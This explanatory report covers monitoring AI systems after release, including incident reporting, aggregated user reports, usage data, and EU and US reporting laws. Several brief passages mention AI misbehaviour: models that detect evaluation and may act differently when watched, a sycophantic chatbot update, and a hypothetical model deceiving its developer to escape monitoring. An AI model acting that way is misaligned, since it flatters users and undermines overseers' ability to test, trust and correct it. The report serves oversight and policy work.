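# Monitoring AI systems after release: combining individual reports with aggregate data

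## What individual reports and aggregate data can each show

Post-deployment monitoring measures how an AI system behaves, and how it affects people, once it is in use. It follows the testing that developers do before release, which includes benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and red-teaming (asking people to provoke bad behaviour). The evidence comes partly from people who report that something went wrong for them and partly from data on how everyone uses the system. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a way to collect such reports and make them lead to action. Whether that can work depends on what the reports can show.

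Testing misses some problems because they are rare. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of finding the problem, while a service that handles 10 million conversations a day will produce it about 100 times a day. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that testers work in controlled settings and that a model can respond differently to the same request on different occasions. It also notes that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently elsewhere. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) points out that a model may perform differently once connected to a web browser, and that nobody can anticipate every consequence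 of two AI systems interacting.

Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" broadly, for any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in operation. Four of their six categories are close to ordinary engineering and legal work: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure holds up, whether it is secure, and whether it complies with the rules. The other two cover how people and the system interact and how the system affects society. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, divide the field by the information needed: which products include a model, how people use those products, and what impacts and incidents follow. They want governments to link these kinds of information. For example, if a rejected applicant complains about an AI system that screens CVs, the complaint does not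 show how many others the system rejected, and counting the CVs it screened would not show whether it discriminated.

### Single reports, aggregated reports and usage data

An individual report is an account of a specific bad experience with an AI system, submitted by someone affected. The affected population is everyone the system can affect, including people who don't use it, such as a patient whose doctor uses an AI note-taker or an applicant rejected by a bank's algorithm.

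A report is also different from an incident, which is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, under broader definitions, nearly did. Two people can report the same incident, and a person can report an experience in which nobody was harmed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that definitions differ on near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes them, while the definition used by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, requires actual harm. There is also no settled rule for whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Two databases can therefore give different totals for the same events.

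A single report can establish that a problem exists if the account checks out, and a transcript helps a good deal in checking it. For some failures that is enough, and one confirmed case of serious injury is a reason to act. But the reporter usually cannot tell whether anyone else had the same experience, or even whether it was a fault. Dai and colleagues cite a study in which participants were unsure whether to call an algorithm's behaviour harmful when they did not know how others had experienced it.

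Aggregated reports, meaning many individual reports about the same system analysed together, remove some of that uncertainty. An analyst can see whether a complaint recurs, which version of the system it began in, and which groups are among the people complaining. Such a pattern, called a signal, suggests a problem and calls for investigation but does not prove that the problem exists. The reports also come only from people who chose to speak up. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis in which posts about therapy, companionship or emotional support on Reddit's ChatGPT forum grew substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Nobody could say what share of all ChatGPT users those posts reflect without data on the users who do not post there.

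An absence of reports is even harder to interpret. In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), widened its investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), to examine how it performs in poor driving conditions. The agency cited nine incidents, with two injuries and one death (Marquette, 2026, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*). The case's list of owner complaints, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), has no entries.

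Usage data, such as conversation logs, error counts and miles driven, covers all or a sample of a system's interactions, whether or not anyone complained. Anthropic's tool Clio, for example, groups conversations with its Claude models by content. Usage data provides the exposure, or the amount of opportunity for harm, such as the number of users, conversations or miles. The harm rate is the number of harms divided by the exposure. This works only if the harm is visible in the data, and often it isn't. A log contains the advice a chatbot gave but not whether the user followed it, and a person who never used the system may not appear in the log. AI companies also hold most of the data.

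People often say "aggregate data" for both aggregated reports and usage data. That is a serviceable umbrella term, but the two support different conclusions.

| Question | Single report | Aggregated reports | Usage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the problem exist? | Yes, if the account holds up | Yes, with more confidence if accounts agree | Only if it leaves a trace that an analyst can recognise |
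| Whom does it hit? | One known case | Groups among those who reported | Groups among users, if the data identifies them |
| How common is it? | Cannot say | A minimum at best | Can say, where the harm is visible |
| Is it growing? | Cannot say | Reports may be growing while the harm is not | Can say, where the harm is visible |

### Why 100 reports can mean almost anything

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an AI assistant that answers questions about prescriptions. In one month, it has 100,000 conversations, each with a different customer, and 100 customers report that it gave them a wrong dose. How often does the assistant give wrong doses?

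The missing piece is the reporting rate, the share of people who submit a report after meeting the problem. If one in a hundred does so, because most never notice the mistake, then the assistant gave 10,000 wrong doses and got one conversation in ten wrong. If four in five do so, because the mistakes were glaring, it gave 125 wrong doses, or one in 800 conversations. The same 100 reports fit a disaster and a fairly rare fault. In general:

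reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

The pharmacy knows the number of reports and the number of conversations, but it can't calculate the failure rate without knowing what share of failures were reported. If every report is accurate and nobody reported twice, it can conclude only that at least one conversation in 1,000 went wrong.

The same gap affects trends and comparisons. If the count rises to 200 the next month, the assistant may have become worse, twice as many customers may have used it, or a newspaper article about the problem may have prompted more people to complain. If older customers are half as likely as younger ones to report a harm, equal numbers of reports from two equally large groups mean that the older customers were harmed twice as often.

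Real counts can differ about as much. In June 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla cars that braked for no apparent reason. The closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 1,182 incidents from the agency's own complaint channel and 25,731 from the manufacturer, among 695,000 cars. That is one incident for every 588 cars in the agency's complaints and one for every 27 in the manufacturer's figures. Neither source recorded a crash or an injury. Anyone relying on the public complaints alone would have estimated the problem at less than a twentieth of the size the manufacturer's count implies.

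### Aggregated individual reporting

An aggregated individual reporting (AIR) mechanism collects individual reports about one system, analyses them over time and ties the results to action. The organisation that collects and analyses the reports, called the administrator, may be the system's operator (first party), an organisation that uses the system (second party) or an outsider such as a regulator or a charity (third party).

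Dai and colleagues discuss the case of a hospital system whose clinicians use an AI scribe, software that writes up medical consultations. The case shows how the three parts fit together. In the *reporting* part, clinicians submit comments on mistakes in particular notes. In the *aggregation* part, the hospital looks for recurring kinds of error across the comments, for example by clustering, which automatically groups texts with similar content. It might find that the scribe tends to make mistakes when a patient must take medicines on a schedule. In the *action* part, the hospital tells the company that makes the scribe about the pattern and gives its clinicians guidelines for using the software.

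The last part of AIR distinguishes it from a suggestion box, because it requires the administrator to act on certain findings. The simplest way to arrange this is to set an action threshold, which is a finding, fixed in advance, that obliges the administrator to act. The action can be as modest as opening a further investigation, which is sensible because a pattern in reports is only a signal.

Dai and colleagues make a normative argument about democracy and two practical claims. The first practical claim is that individual reports reveal problems nobody had foreseen. Aviation and medicine have long experience of this, but the evidence there comes largely from professionals reporting on their own field. For the general public, the evidence is mostly informal, such as the posts that led OpenAI to withdraw a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. As Dai and colleagues concede, social media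 favours faults that make an entertaining or alarming post, and the main study of such "everyday audits" began from cases that were already prominent. Ordinary users can plainly find problems that developers missed, but it is not known how well they would find a dull fault that affects few people.

Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Automated monitoring therefore left a large gap, though the figure does not show how many of those people were members of the public.

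The other claim is that aggregation makes reports usable. Dai and colleagues compare two US reporting systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. As far as Dai and colleagues know, the collected complaints have not led to wider enforcement or legislation. Analysts for the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System instead watch for side effects that appear unusually often with a given vaccine. After doctors had noticed heart inflammation following COVID-19 vaccination, analysis of these reports helped show that the risk was concentrated in younger men.

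This is suggestive, but finance and vaccines differ in many ways besides aggregation. Good aggregation also doesn't guarantee action. Mozilla used a browser extension to collect YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching, and found that non-English speakers fared worst. YouTube responded with public statements but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. By contrast, FairFare, which pooled pay data from rideshare drivers, directly affected legislation. Dai and colleagues say aggregation is necessary for high-level action but may not be sufficient, and they accept that some harms are not statistical.

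The paper's abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, titled *Mechanisms for Aggregated Individual Reporting Should be Established for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, states that reports "can identify" new insights and that aggregation "can be uniquely useful". The longer version uses "identifies" and "is" instead, but the evidence better supports the abstract's more guarded wording.

### What exists already

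The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor scans the news, but an entry in either is typically a news event, which can involve any AI system anywhere. A participant in the NIST workshops complained that incidents "are so dependent on news coverage". OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026), for example, is a single entry with an AI-generated summary, though the case drew more than a thousand complaints. Adding up such entries shows what the news reports about AI, but not how any one system behaves in detail.

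Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for flaws they find, concern particular systems and lead to repairs. However, companies usually fix the flaws one at a time, without analyzing the submissions as a group. LMArena, by contrast, combines people's votes on the answers of competing language models into a ranking. A developer can learn from the ranking that users prefer a rival's model, but not which failure to fix.

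In June 2026, Dai and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no public AIR mechanism for an AI system was in mainstream use. As of December 2026, that still appears to be true for chatbots and other general-purpose models.

The nearest candidate is in California, where the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has a portal for confidential reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and the public (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines these incidents very narrowly. They are death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters; death or injury from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk (one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage); and a model deceiving its own developer in a way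 that raises such a risk. Someone who got bad medical advice from a chatbot would ordinarily have no incident to report under this definition. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. From January 2027 it will publish a yearly anonymised summary, but the law does not require any response to patterns in the reports.

For cars, a small number of individual reports can be enough to open an investigation. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, covering about 2.88 million vehicles, on the basis of 44 complaints and 14 crash and media reports. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) sorts the complaints into overlapping groups: 18 concerned red lights, 18 concerned driving into opposing lanes or the wrong way, and 6 concerned going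 straight from turn-only lanes or turning from through lanes. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

NHTSA's case includes reporting, aggregation and action, although its reporting channel covers vehicle defects of every kind and the agency apparently opened the case on its own judgement, without an action threshold. By December 2025 it had 62 complaints, but these still could not show how often FSD runs a red light. The agency therefore used its legal powers, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), to demand that Tesla provide the miles travelled each month with the system engaged and without it.

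## Choosing who runs the monitoring and what it covers

The pharmacy chain's assistant probably runs on a language model that another company trained, and the same model may be used in many other products. If the chain collects reports about its own assistant, it can learn that the assistant confuses two drugs, but not whether the model makes the same mistake in other products. The model's developer could compare products, but it may never hear from the pharmacy's customers because they don't know which company trained the model.

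Monitoring can work whether it covers a model or a single product. Dai and colleagues let the administrator choose. Their examples include a general-purpose model, a single product and a loan algorithm that several banks use. A sensible rule is to cover whatever the administrator can change or influence, and to record the product, model and version so that someone else can trace a fault further up the supply chain.

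Whatever the monitoring covers, most reports will probably go to the company that deals with the customer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported a problem with a product. These consumers told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. A developer or regulator will miss most reports unless it arranges for the companies that deal with customers to pass them on.

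### Who counts as affected

The administrator can accept reports from users alone, from users and the people close to them, or from anyone the system affects. The hospital's scribe project accepted reports only from the clinicians who use the software. Clinicians can catch many errors, but a patient may be the only person who knows that a note lists a medicine they never took.

A wider definition of who can report matters most when the user doesn't think anything is wrong. Dai and colleagues describe Reddit threads from 2025 about people who appeared to develop "spiritual delusions" through long conversations with ChatGPT. Someone who believes a chatbot has revealed their special destiny is unlikely to report a malfunction, but their partner might. The partner couldn't use a "report" button that only the account holder can see.

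Inviting more groups to report brings in some new information and many duplicates. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, which estimated that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received reports of 91% of them. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7% that others had also reported. The administrator therefore needs a way to match accounts of the same event, or it will count some events twice.

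### First, second or third party

The position of the organization running the monitoring determines what it can learn and how it can act on the findings. Regulators and charities are both third parties, but their powers differ so much that they need separate columns in the table.

| | First party | Second party | Regulator (third party) | Charity or researchers (third party) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
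| Example | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | A hospital, for its AI scribe | NHTSA, for Tesla's software | Mozilla, for YouTube |
| Access to data | Full, including the dates of updates | Its own use of the system | Little at first, but it may have power to demand more | Almost nothing beyond the reports |
| Power to change the system | Direct | Can stop or restrict its own use and press the supplier | Can order changes where the law allows | Publicity and lawsuits |
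| Independence from the developer | None | Partial, since it chose the product | High, though politics can interfere | High, unless the developer pays |
| Funding | The company's budget | The organisation's budget | Public money | Often grants, which can run out |

A first party can act much faster than anyone else. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within about a week, which no outsider could have done. But a first party can also define the system so narrowly that awkward reports fall outside it, ignore the results, or keep them to itself.

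The pharmacy chain could also run the monitoring, though it is easy to overlook. It cannot retrain the model, but it can read the assistant's conversations, compare them with prescriptions and switch the assistant off immediately. Because it does business with the supplier, its complaints carry some weight. However, it sees only its own customers, and it may not want to admit that it bought a bad product.

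Charities and researchers are independent but have hardly any data. A regulator can have both independence and data if the law lets it demand records. But it may not be the best recipient for every kind of report, because people who fear punishment keep quiet, and Wei and Heim note that regulators may avoid inviting reports that could make them look bad.

Pilots and other aviation staff report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of the US aviation regulator, the FAA. NASA does not regulate airlines itself. It removes the reporters' identities, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has collected more than two million reports since it began in 1975.

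The US railway regulator copied the aviation scheme, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. An independent administrator is therefore not enough to make companies join. The FAA had involved the industry early in designing its scheme, and airline staff gained protection by reporting. Wei and Heim point out that AI resembles rail more than aviation in some respects, because developers compete hard, share little technical information and have almost no unions to help run such a scheme.

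For a widely used chatbot, the most practical arrangement is probably for the company to collect the reports, because it has the conversations and can fix the fault, and for a regulator to have the right to inspect the reports and the data behind them. Without that right, the public has to rely on the company's own account of what it found.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts most monitoring duties on providers, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name. Article 72 requires the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report "serious incidents" to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules.

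A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

According to Sidhu and colleagues, the provider has 2 days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other incidents, but it doesn't have to report near misses. It can send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

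These duties have little practical effect yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change Article 73, but it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

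The amendment also gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires. That leaves providers three months before the first duties begin. The rules generally don't apply to a high-risk system already on sale when they start, unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore sell an old hiring tool for years without having to report under Article 73 that it discriminates.

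Members of the public, like anyone else with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act, can also complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The Commission's AI Office is now the main enforcer for assistants built by the same company as their underlying model, such as ChatGPT. The amendment allows the AI Office to use its investigative powers after a complaint but doesn't require it to. These powers include ordering a company to give access to its system and keep its data.

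A complaint under Article 85 must concern a breach of the law, which is harder for a customer to recognise than a bad experience. Authorities must take complaints into account in their surveillance work, but Article 85 doesn't require them to look for patterns across complaints or publish any they find. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches, which mainly helps employees and contractors.

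The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have further duties, which most of them meet by following the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice. Signatories commit to monitoring their models after release, and the code suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties. Signatories also report serious incidents to the AI Office under deadlines like those in Article 73, plus a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

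So far this has not given the Commission a complete picture. In November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to a press report that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Having to ask for the number of incidents suggests that the Commission did not have full reports. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, politicians and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

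### What American law requires

California's SB 53 covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning the largest and most capable ones. They must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report through the portal, under the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The scheme has not published any combined results yet because the first summary is not due until 2027.

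New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Sidhu and colleagues found that the final version adopts California's definition instead. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour reporting deadline and a new state office that would issue annual reports. The law takes effect in January 2027.

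| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Do near misses count? | Who receives reports | Combined or published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems must | 2, 10 or 15 days | No | National authority or AI Office | No duty to publish |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone may | None | Only if someone broke the law | National authority or AI Office | No duty to publish |
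| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most powerful models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Not on their own | AI Office | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers must; the public may | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Only some deception by a model | Cal OES, or another authority in imminent danger | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers must | 72 hours | As in California | A new state office | Annual reports |

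These rules differ in which incidents must be reported. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant recommends a wrong dose and a customer dies. If the assistant counts as high-risk, its provider will have to report the death under Article 73 once the postponed rules apply. If a pharmacist catches the error in time, the provider won't have to report it under that article. In California, neither the death nor the caught error is a critical safety incident, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold.

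If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and thereby raises the risk of a catastrophe, but nobody gets hurt, the developer must report it in California but not under Article 73. A developer that sells in both California and the EU therefore needs two tests for what to report, and the two sets of reports cannot be meaningfully added together.

Since 2023, China's rules for generative AI have required service providers to give users a way to report problems, as Wei and Heim note. Companies must also report "illegal content" to the government, so a reporting duty can serve censorship as well as safety.

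### Designs drawn from other industries

In 2024 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a broader American system with three channels. Organisations would have to report certain incidents. Individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, usually to a government agency or professional body. The public, journalists and watchdogs could use a third channel for "citizen reporting". A central authority would set minimum requirements that agencies could adapt to their own fields, and an independent agency would investigate the most serious cases, as transport safety boards do.

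CSET wants all the channels because each leaves gaps. In health care, relying on voluntary reports left incidents unreported and produced data that was hard to compare.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the design of 11 systems in medicine, transport and digital security. They propose mandatory reporting at first only for a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, with voluntary reporting for less serious harms. Regulators would review the list regularly and widen it as they gained experience.

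The monitoring would build on existing reporting systems. For example, a failure in an AI medical device would be reported to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already collects reports about devices. Companies that reported promptly would get some legal protection, and outside researchers could study anonymised data.

Wei and Heim don't recommend a single design. From nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides, they derive seven choices that anyone setting up a system has to make:

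- whether the goal is to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable
- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether the system covers safety, security or violations of rights
- whether it covers hazards and near misses or only actual harm
- whether reporting is mandatory
- who can know the reporter's identity
- what happens after a report arrives

The goal of the monitoring limits most of the other choices. A pilot will describe a mistake to an agency that wants to learn from it, but probably not to one that might fine them for it. Few systems are meant for both learning and enforcement, and Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both may need two systems. Aviation has two, one that collects pilots' reports of mistakes and another that requires airlines to report certain accidents to the FAA.

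There is also a good case for collecting near misses. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. An administrator that accepts only reports of serious injury would miss most of the available warnings. The proportion may be quite different for AI, where many failures leave no visible trace. The EU and California have chosen incident definitions that exclude nearly all of these less serious reports.

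CSET and Gailmard and colleagues disagree mainly about how much to ask for at the start. Starting with a short list is more realistic for an agency with few staff, but a list can include only the kinds of event that its writers have thought of. An agency that wants to discover unforeseen problems will therefore have to rely mostly on voluntary reports. If it treats them as an optional extra, it will mainly find problems it already suspected.

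None of these designs is aggregated individual reporting on its own, because they mostly cover incidents across many AI systems. They could provide parts of it, especially legal protection for people who report and a right for outsiders to see data.

### The case against mandatory reporting

A reporting duty takes up staff time, can overwhelm an agency with trivial reports and may create evidence for lawsuits. In the United States, 22 federal agencies have imposed at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad or vague criteria make it harder to spot the reports that matter.

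Legal risk can also lead companies to share less information. Wei and Heim describe firms that keep fewer records because a court might later demand them. They also cite car manufacturers that gave NHTSA misleading answers and denied that defects existed. One of these manufacturers later recalled its cars for the problem the agency had identified.

The burden of reporting depends largely on how the system is designed. A clear threshold keeps out trivial reports, a short first notice gives the company time to investigate, and a shared form spares it from describing the same event to several agencies. To limit legal exposure, Gailmard and colleagues propose a safe harbour that would shield a company from punitive enforcement if it reported promptly and had not been wilfully negligent. Protection seems to matter to individuals too. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they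 would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

Some evidence also suggests that mandates work. Wei and Heim cite research on American state laws that required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies took more care. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by a further 13.1%. In medicine, one analysis estimated that manufacturers legally required to report supplied 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database.

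This doesn't prove that the benefits would exceed the costs for AI, and Wei and Heim say they did not attempt that calculation. Still, the objection is weak for deaths and serious injuries, which are important to investigate and few enough to report. It is much stronger against a duty to report every minor failure of a chatbot with millions of users, where voluntary reports and usage data would cost less and probably reveal more.

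A company under a reporting mandate can also declare only the problems it knows about. If the developer of the pharmacy's assistant gives customers no way to report a wrong dose, it will have few to declare, and its clean record will be little evidence that the assistant is safe. Lawmakers who want useful reports from companies have good reason to require a channel for user reports as well.

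## Collecting reports of problems nobody anticipated

Suppose the pharmacy chain lets customers report problems with the assistant. It doesn't know what they will report, so a checklist of expected faults would miss the most interesting cases. If the form were only an empty text box, many reports would lack the details an analyst needs to find the conversation or compare it with others. The form has to let customers describe any problem in their own words and also collect a few facts in a fixed format.

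### What to ask

FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting flaws in any AI system, is a useful model. It builds on a 2025 proposal by some of its designers. To develop it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 existing forms, which had between 7 and 53 fields, and consulted 49 experts, including AI developers, security specialists and academics. People who find flaws wanted short forms, while the organisations that receive reports wanted more detail.

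FLARE-AI has up to 30 fields, six of which are required: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Reporters first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone could exploit the flaw on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. The other two answers determine which further questions appear.

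A pharmacy customer needs something simpler. These are the fields the chain should consider:

| Field | What it makes possible later | Cost in effort | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, model and version | Tracing a fault to an update or a supplier | None if software fills it in, high if the customer must find out | Low |
| What happened, and what should have happened | Discovering kinds of problem that nobody listed in advance | A few minutes of writing | People may include names or health details |
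| Transcript | Checking the account and reproducing the fault | One click, or tedious copying | High, since a conversation can reveal much more than the fault |
| Context | Seeing that a fault occurs only in some settings, such as in Spanish or with liquid medicines | A sentence or two | Moderate |
| Severity | Handling urgent reports first | One click | Low |
| Who was affected | Comparing groups, and finding harm to people who don't use the system | Low, if the reporter knows | High for details such as ethnicity or illness |
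| One exchange or a longer period | Separating a single wrong answer from a gradual problem | One click, but a long story takes longer to tell | High if the evidence is weeks of conversations |
| Contact details | Asking further questions and recognising repeat reporters | Low | High, and may deter people who fear consequences |

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, how the person reached it (through a website or another company's product, for example) and the location. Customers can almost never supply the version, and most existing forms have a field only for the model's name. A "report" button inside the pharmacy's chat window could automatically attach the version, the time and a link to the conversation. People who report on someone else's behalf would need a separate web page that accepts "unknown" as an answer.

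FLARE-AI has separate ratings for severity to the individual and severity to society. Academics had pointed out that a chatbot's flattery may do little harm to one person but a great deal across millions. The distinction is sensible, but a customer can confidently judge only the severity to the individual. The administrator should treat the societal rating as a guess and check it against data on how many people had the problem.

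The reporting form should accept a range of dates, several conversations, or an account from a relative who has no transcript. A date and a single transcript are enough to describe one wrong dose, but not a case where the assistant encouraged a customer, a little more at each refill, to stop taking a medicine, because each answer may look harmless by itself.

To find unforeseen problems, the pharmacy should probably let customers describe what happened before they choose a category. In FLARE-AI, reporters choose the kinds of impact first, which helps them write a description that fits the categories and makes the report easier to send to the right team. But a customer who has just ticked "wrong dose" may leave out something stranger that the assistant also did. The pharmacy should also leave out questions about causes, since customers can't know whether a fault comes from a model's training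 data or its instructions.

The risk to privacy depends partly on how a report is handled after it is submitted. FLARE-AI is designed to replace the reporter's identity with a code, scan the text for personal information, and share full technical details with developers but fewer with public databases. For a pharmacy, these protections are close to essential because almost every report will contain health information.

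Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI produces more or better reports. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and the designers fixed problems such as confusing terms. Longpre and colleagues leave measuring its effect on reporting rates to future research.

### Why users notice what experts miss

A few years ago, Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping software seemed to keep white faces in the frame more often than Black ones. They tested it on more pictures, posted the results, and argued about each other's evidence. Researchers call this "everyday algorithm auditing" and have described similar cases involving image search, machine translation and online reviews.

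Experts may miss such problems because they lack the cultural background to recognise an offensive result, or because they never use the system in the setting where the fault appears. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) adds that experts can test only the hypotheses they think of. The team built a tool that let laypeople examine Perspective API, which rates how toxic a comment is. According to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, the laypeople found the problems experts already knew about and some biases nobody had flagged before.

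The most detailed evidence on how users do this comes from *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022), a study of 23 ordinary users. In interviews, participants searched Google Images for things like "wedding" and said what they thought of the results. They usually spotted the bias the researchers had in mind and then pointed out others. For example, many remarked that the wedding pictures included no disabled people.

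Over the next 14 days, 22 of the participants filed 160 reports of possibly harmful behaviour by online systems. Each report was to include a screenshot, a description, and an explanation of how the person had found the problem and whom it might harm. The participants had come across 74 of the problems in everyday use and found the other 86 by looking for them. An administrator who relies on accidental discoveries may therefore miss many problems that a small group would find by searching.

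In 77 of the reports, participants said the problem was both harmful and caused by an algorithm. The researchers had encouraged them to submit doubtful cases, so the rest were not necessarily mistakes. An open channel will still bring in many reports that need sorting, but requiring reporters to be certain would exclude some of the most interesting ones.

People's own experience of prejudice strongly influenced where they looked. This helps them find problems that experts overlook, but a group of reporters also tends to miss problems outside its members' experience. The study attracted half as many men as women, even though the researchers invited every man who filled in the screening form. Nobody who described themselves as very conservative applied. If the people who volunteer to report on the pharmacy's assistant are mostly young and comfortable with technology, they may never notice that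 it confuses older customers.

DeVos and colleagues also had participants discuss some of the reports in groups of three to five. The discussions helped people decide whether something was really a problem and what evidence was missing. But the first group took so long to review 11 reports that later groups received only six. Group review therefore suits a small number of puzzling reports but is impractical for thousands.

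This research shows that ordinary people can find bias once someone has explained the idea, given them examples and offered them money. It doesn't show how many would report a problem unprompted, and the researchers did not give experts the same task for comparison.

### What doctors reported about an AI scribe

Doctors who report during a working day behave differently from volunteers in a study. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined comments from a large US hospital system that offers several AI scribes. Doctors using one of them, Abridge, could type a comment about any note in the app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used Abridge in 50,123 consultations, but only 55 of them left a comment. They wrote 467 comments in total, fewer than one per 100 consultations, and one doctor wrote 151 of them.

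To cluster the comments, the researchers first converted each one into numbers that represent its meaning. The first attempt left 148 comments ungrouped, even though they clearly included safety problems. The researchers then removed 77 comments unrelated to safety, such as praise and feature requests, and grouped the remaining 390 again, which produced clearer groups.

| Group of comments | Number | Share | Typical complaint |
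|---|---|---|---|
| Medication errors | 72 | 18.5% | Misspelled drug names, wrong doses |
| Sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% | Missing symptoms or a sleep centre's phone number |
| Wording and references to patients | 61 | 15.6% | Wrong names or pronouns |
| Records of discussions | 59 | 15.1% | Missing risks and benefits of surgery |
| Mistaken identity | 37 | 9.5% | A relative's words attributed to the patient |
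| Formatting | 34 | 8.7% | Information in the wrong section |
| Assessment and plan | 32 | 8.2% | Missing or disorganised information |
| History and plan | 28 | 7.2% | Missing diagnoses, issues nobody had discussed |

Medication errors are the largest group and are clearly worth investigating, but the percentages are shares of the comments, not of the notes. The researchers also sorted the comments rather loosely, counting missing phone numbers and untidy formatting as "safety" problems alongside invented diagnoses.

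The second-largest group of comments appears to come from one sleep specialist. These comments show that the scribe made mistakes in sleep medicine, but not that it performed worse there than in cardiology, because cardiologists may have chosen not to comment.

The researchers kept at most ten comments from each doctor to limit the influence of heavy reporters. This affected only five doctors but left just 101 comments. If the counts before and after the limit cover the same data, those five doctors had written about 87% of the safety-related comments.

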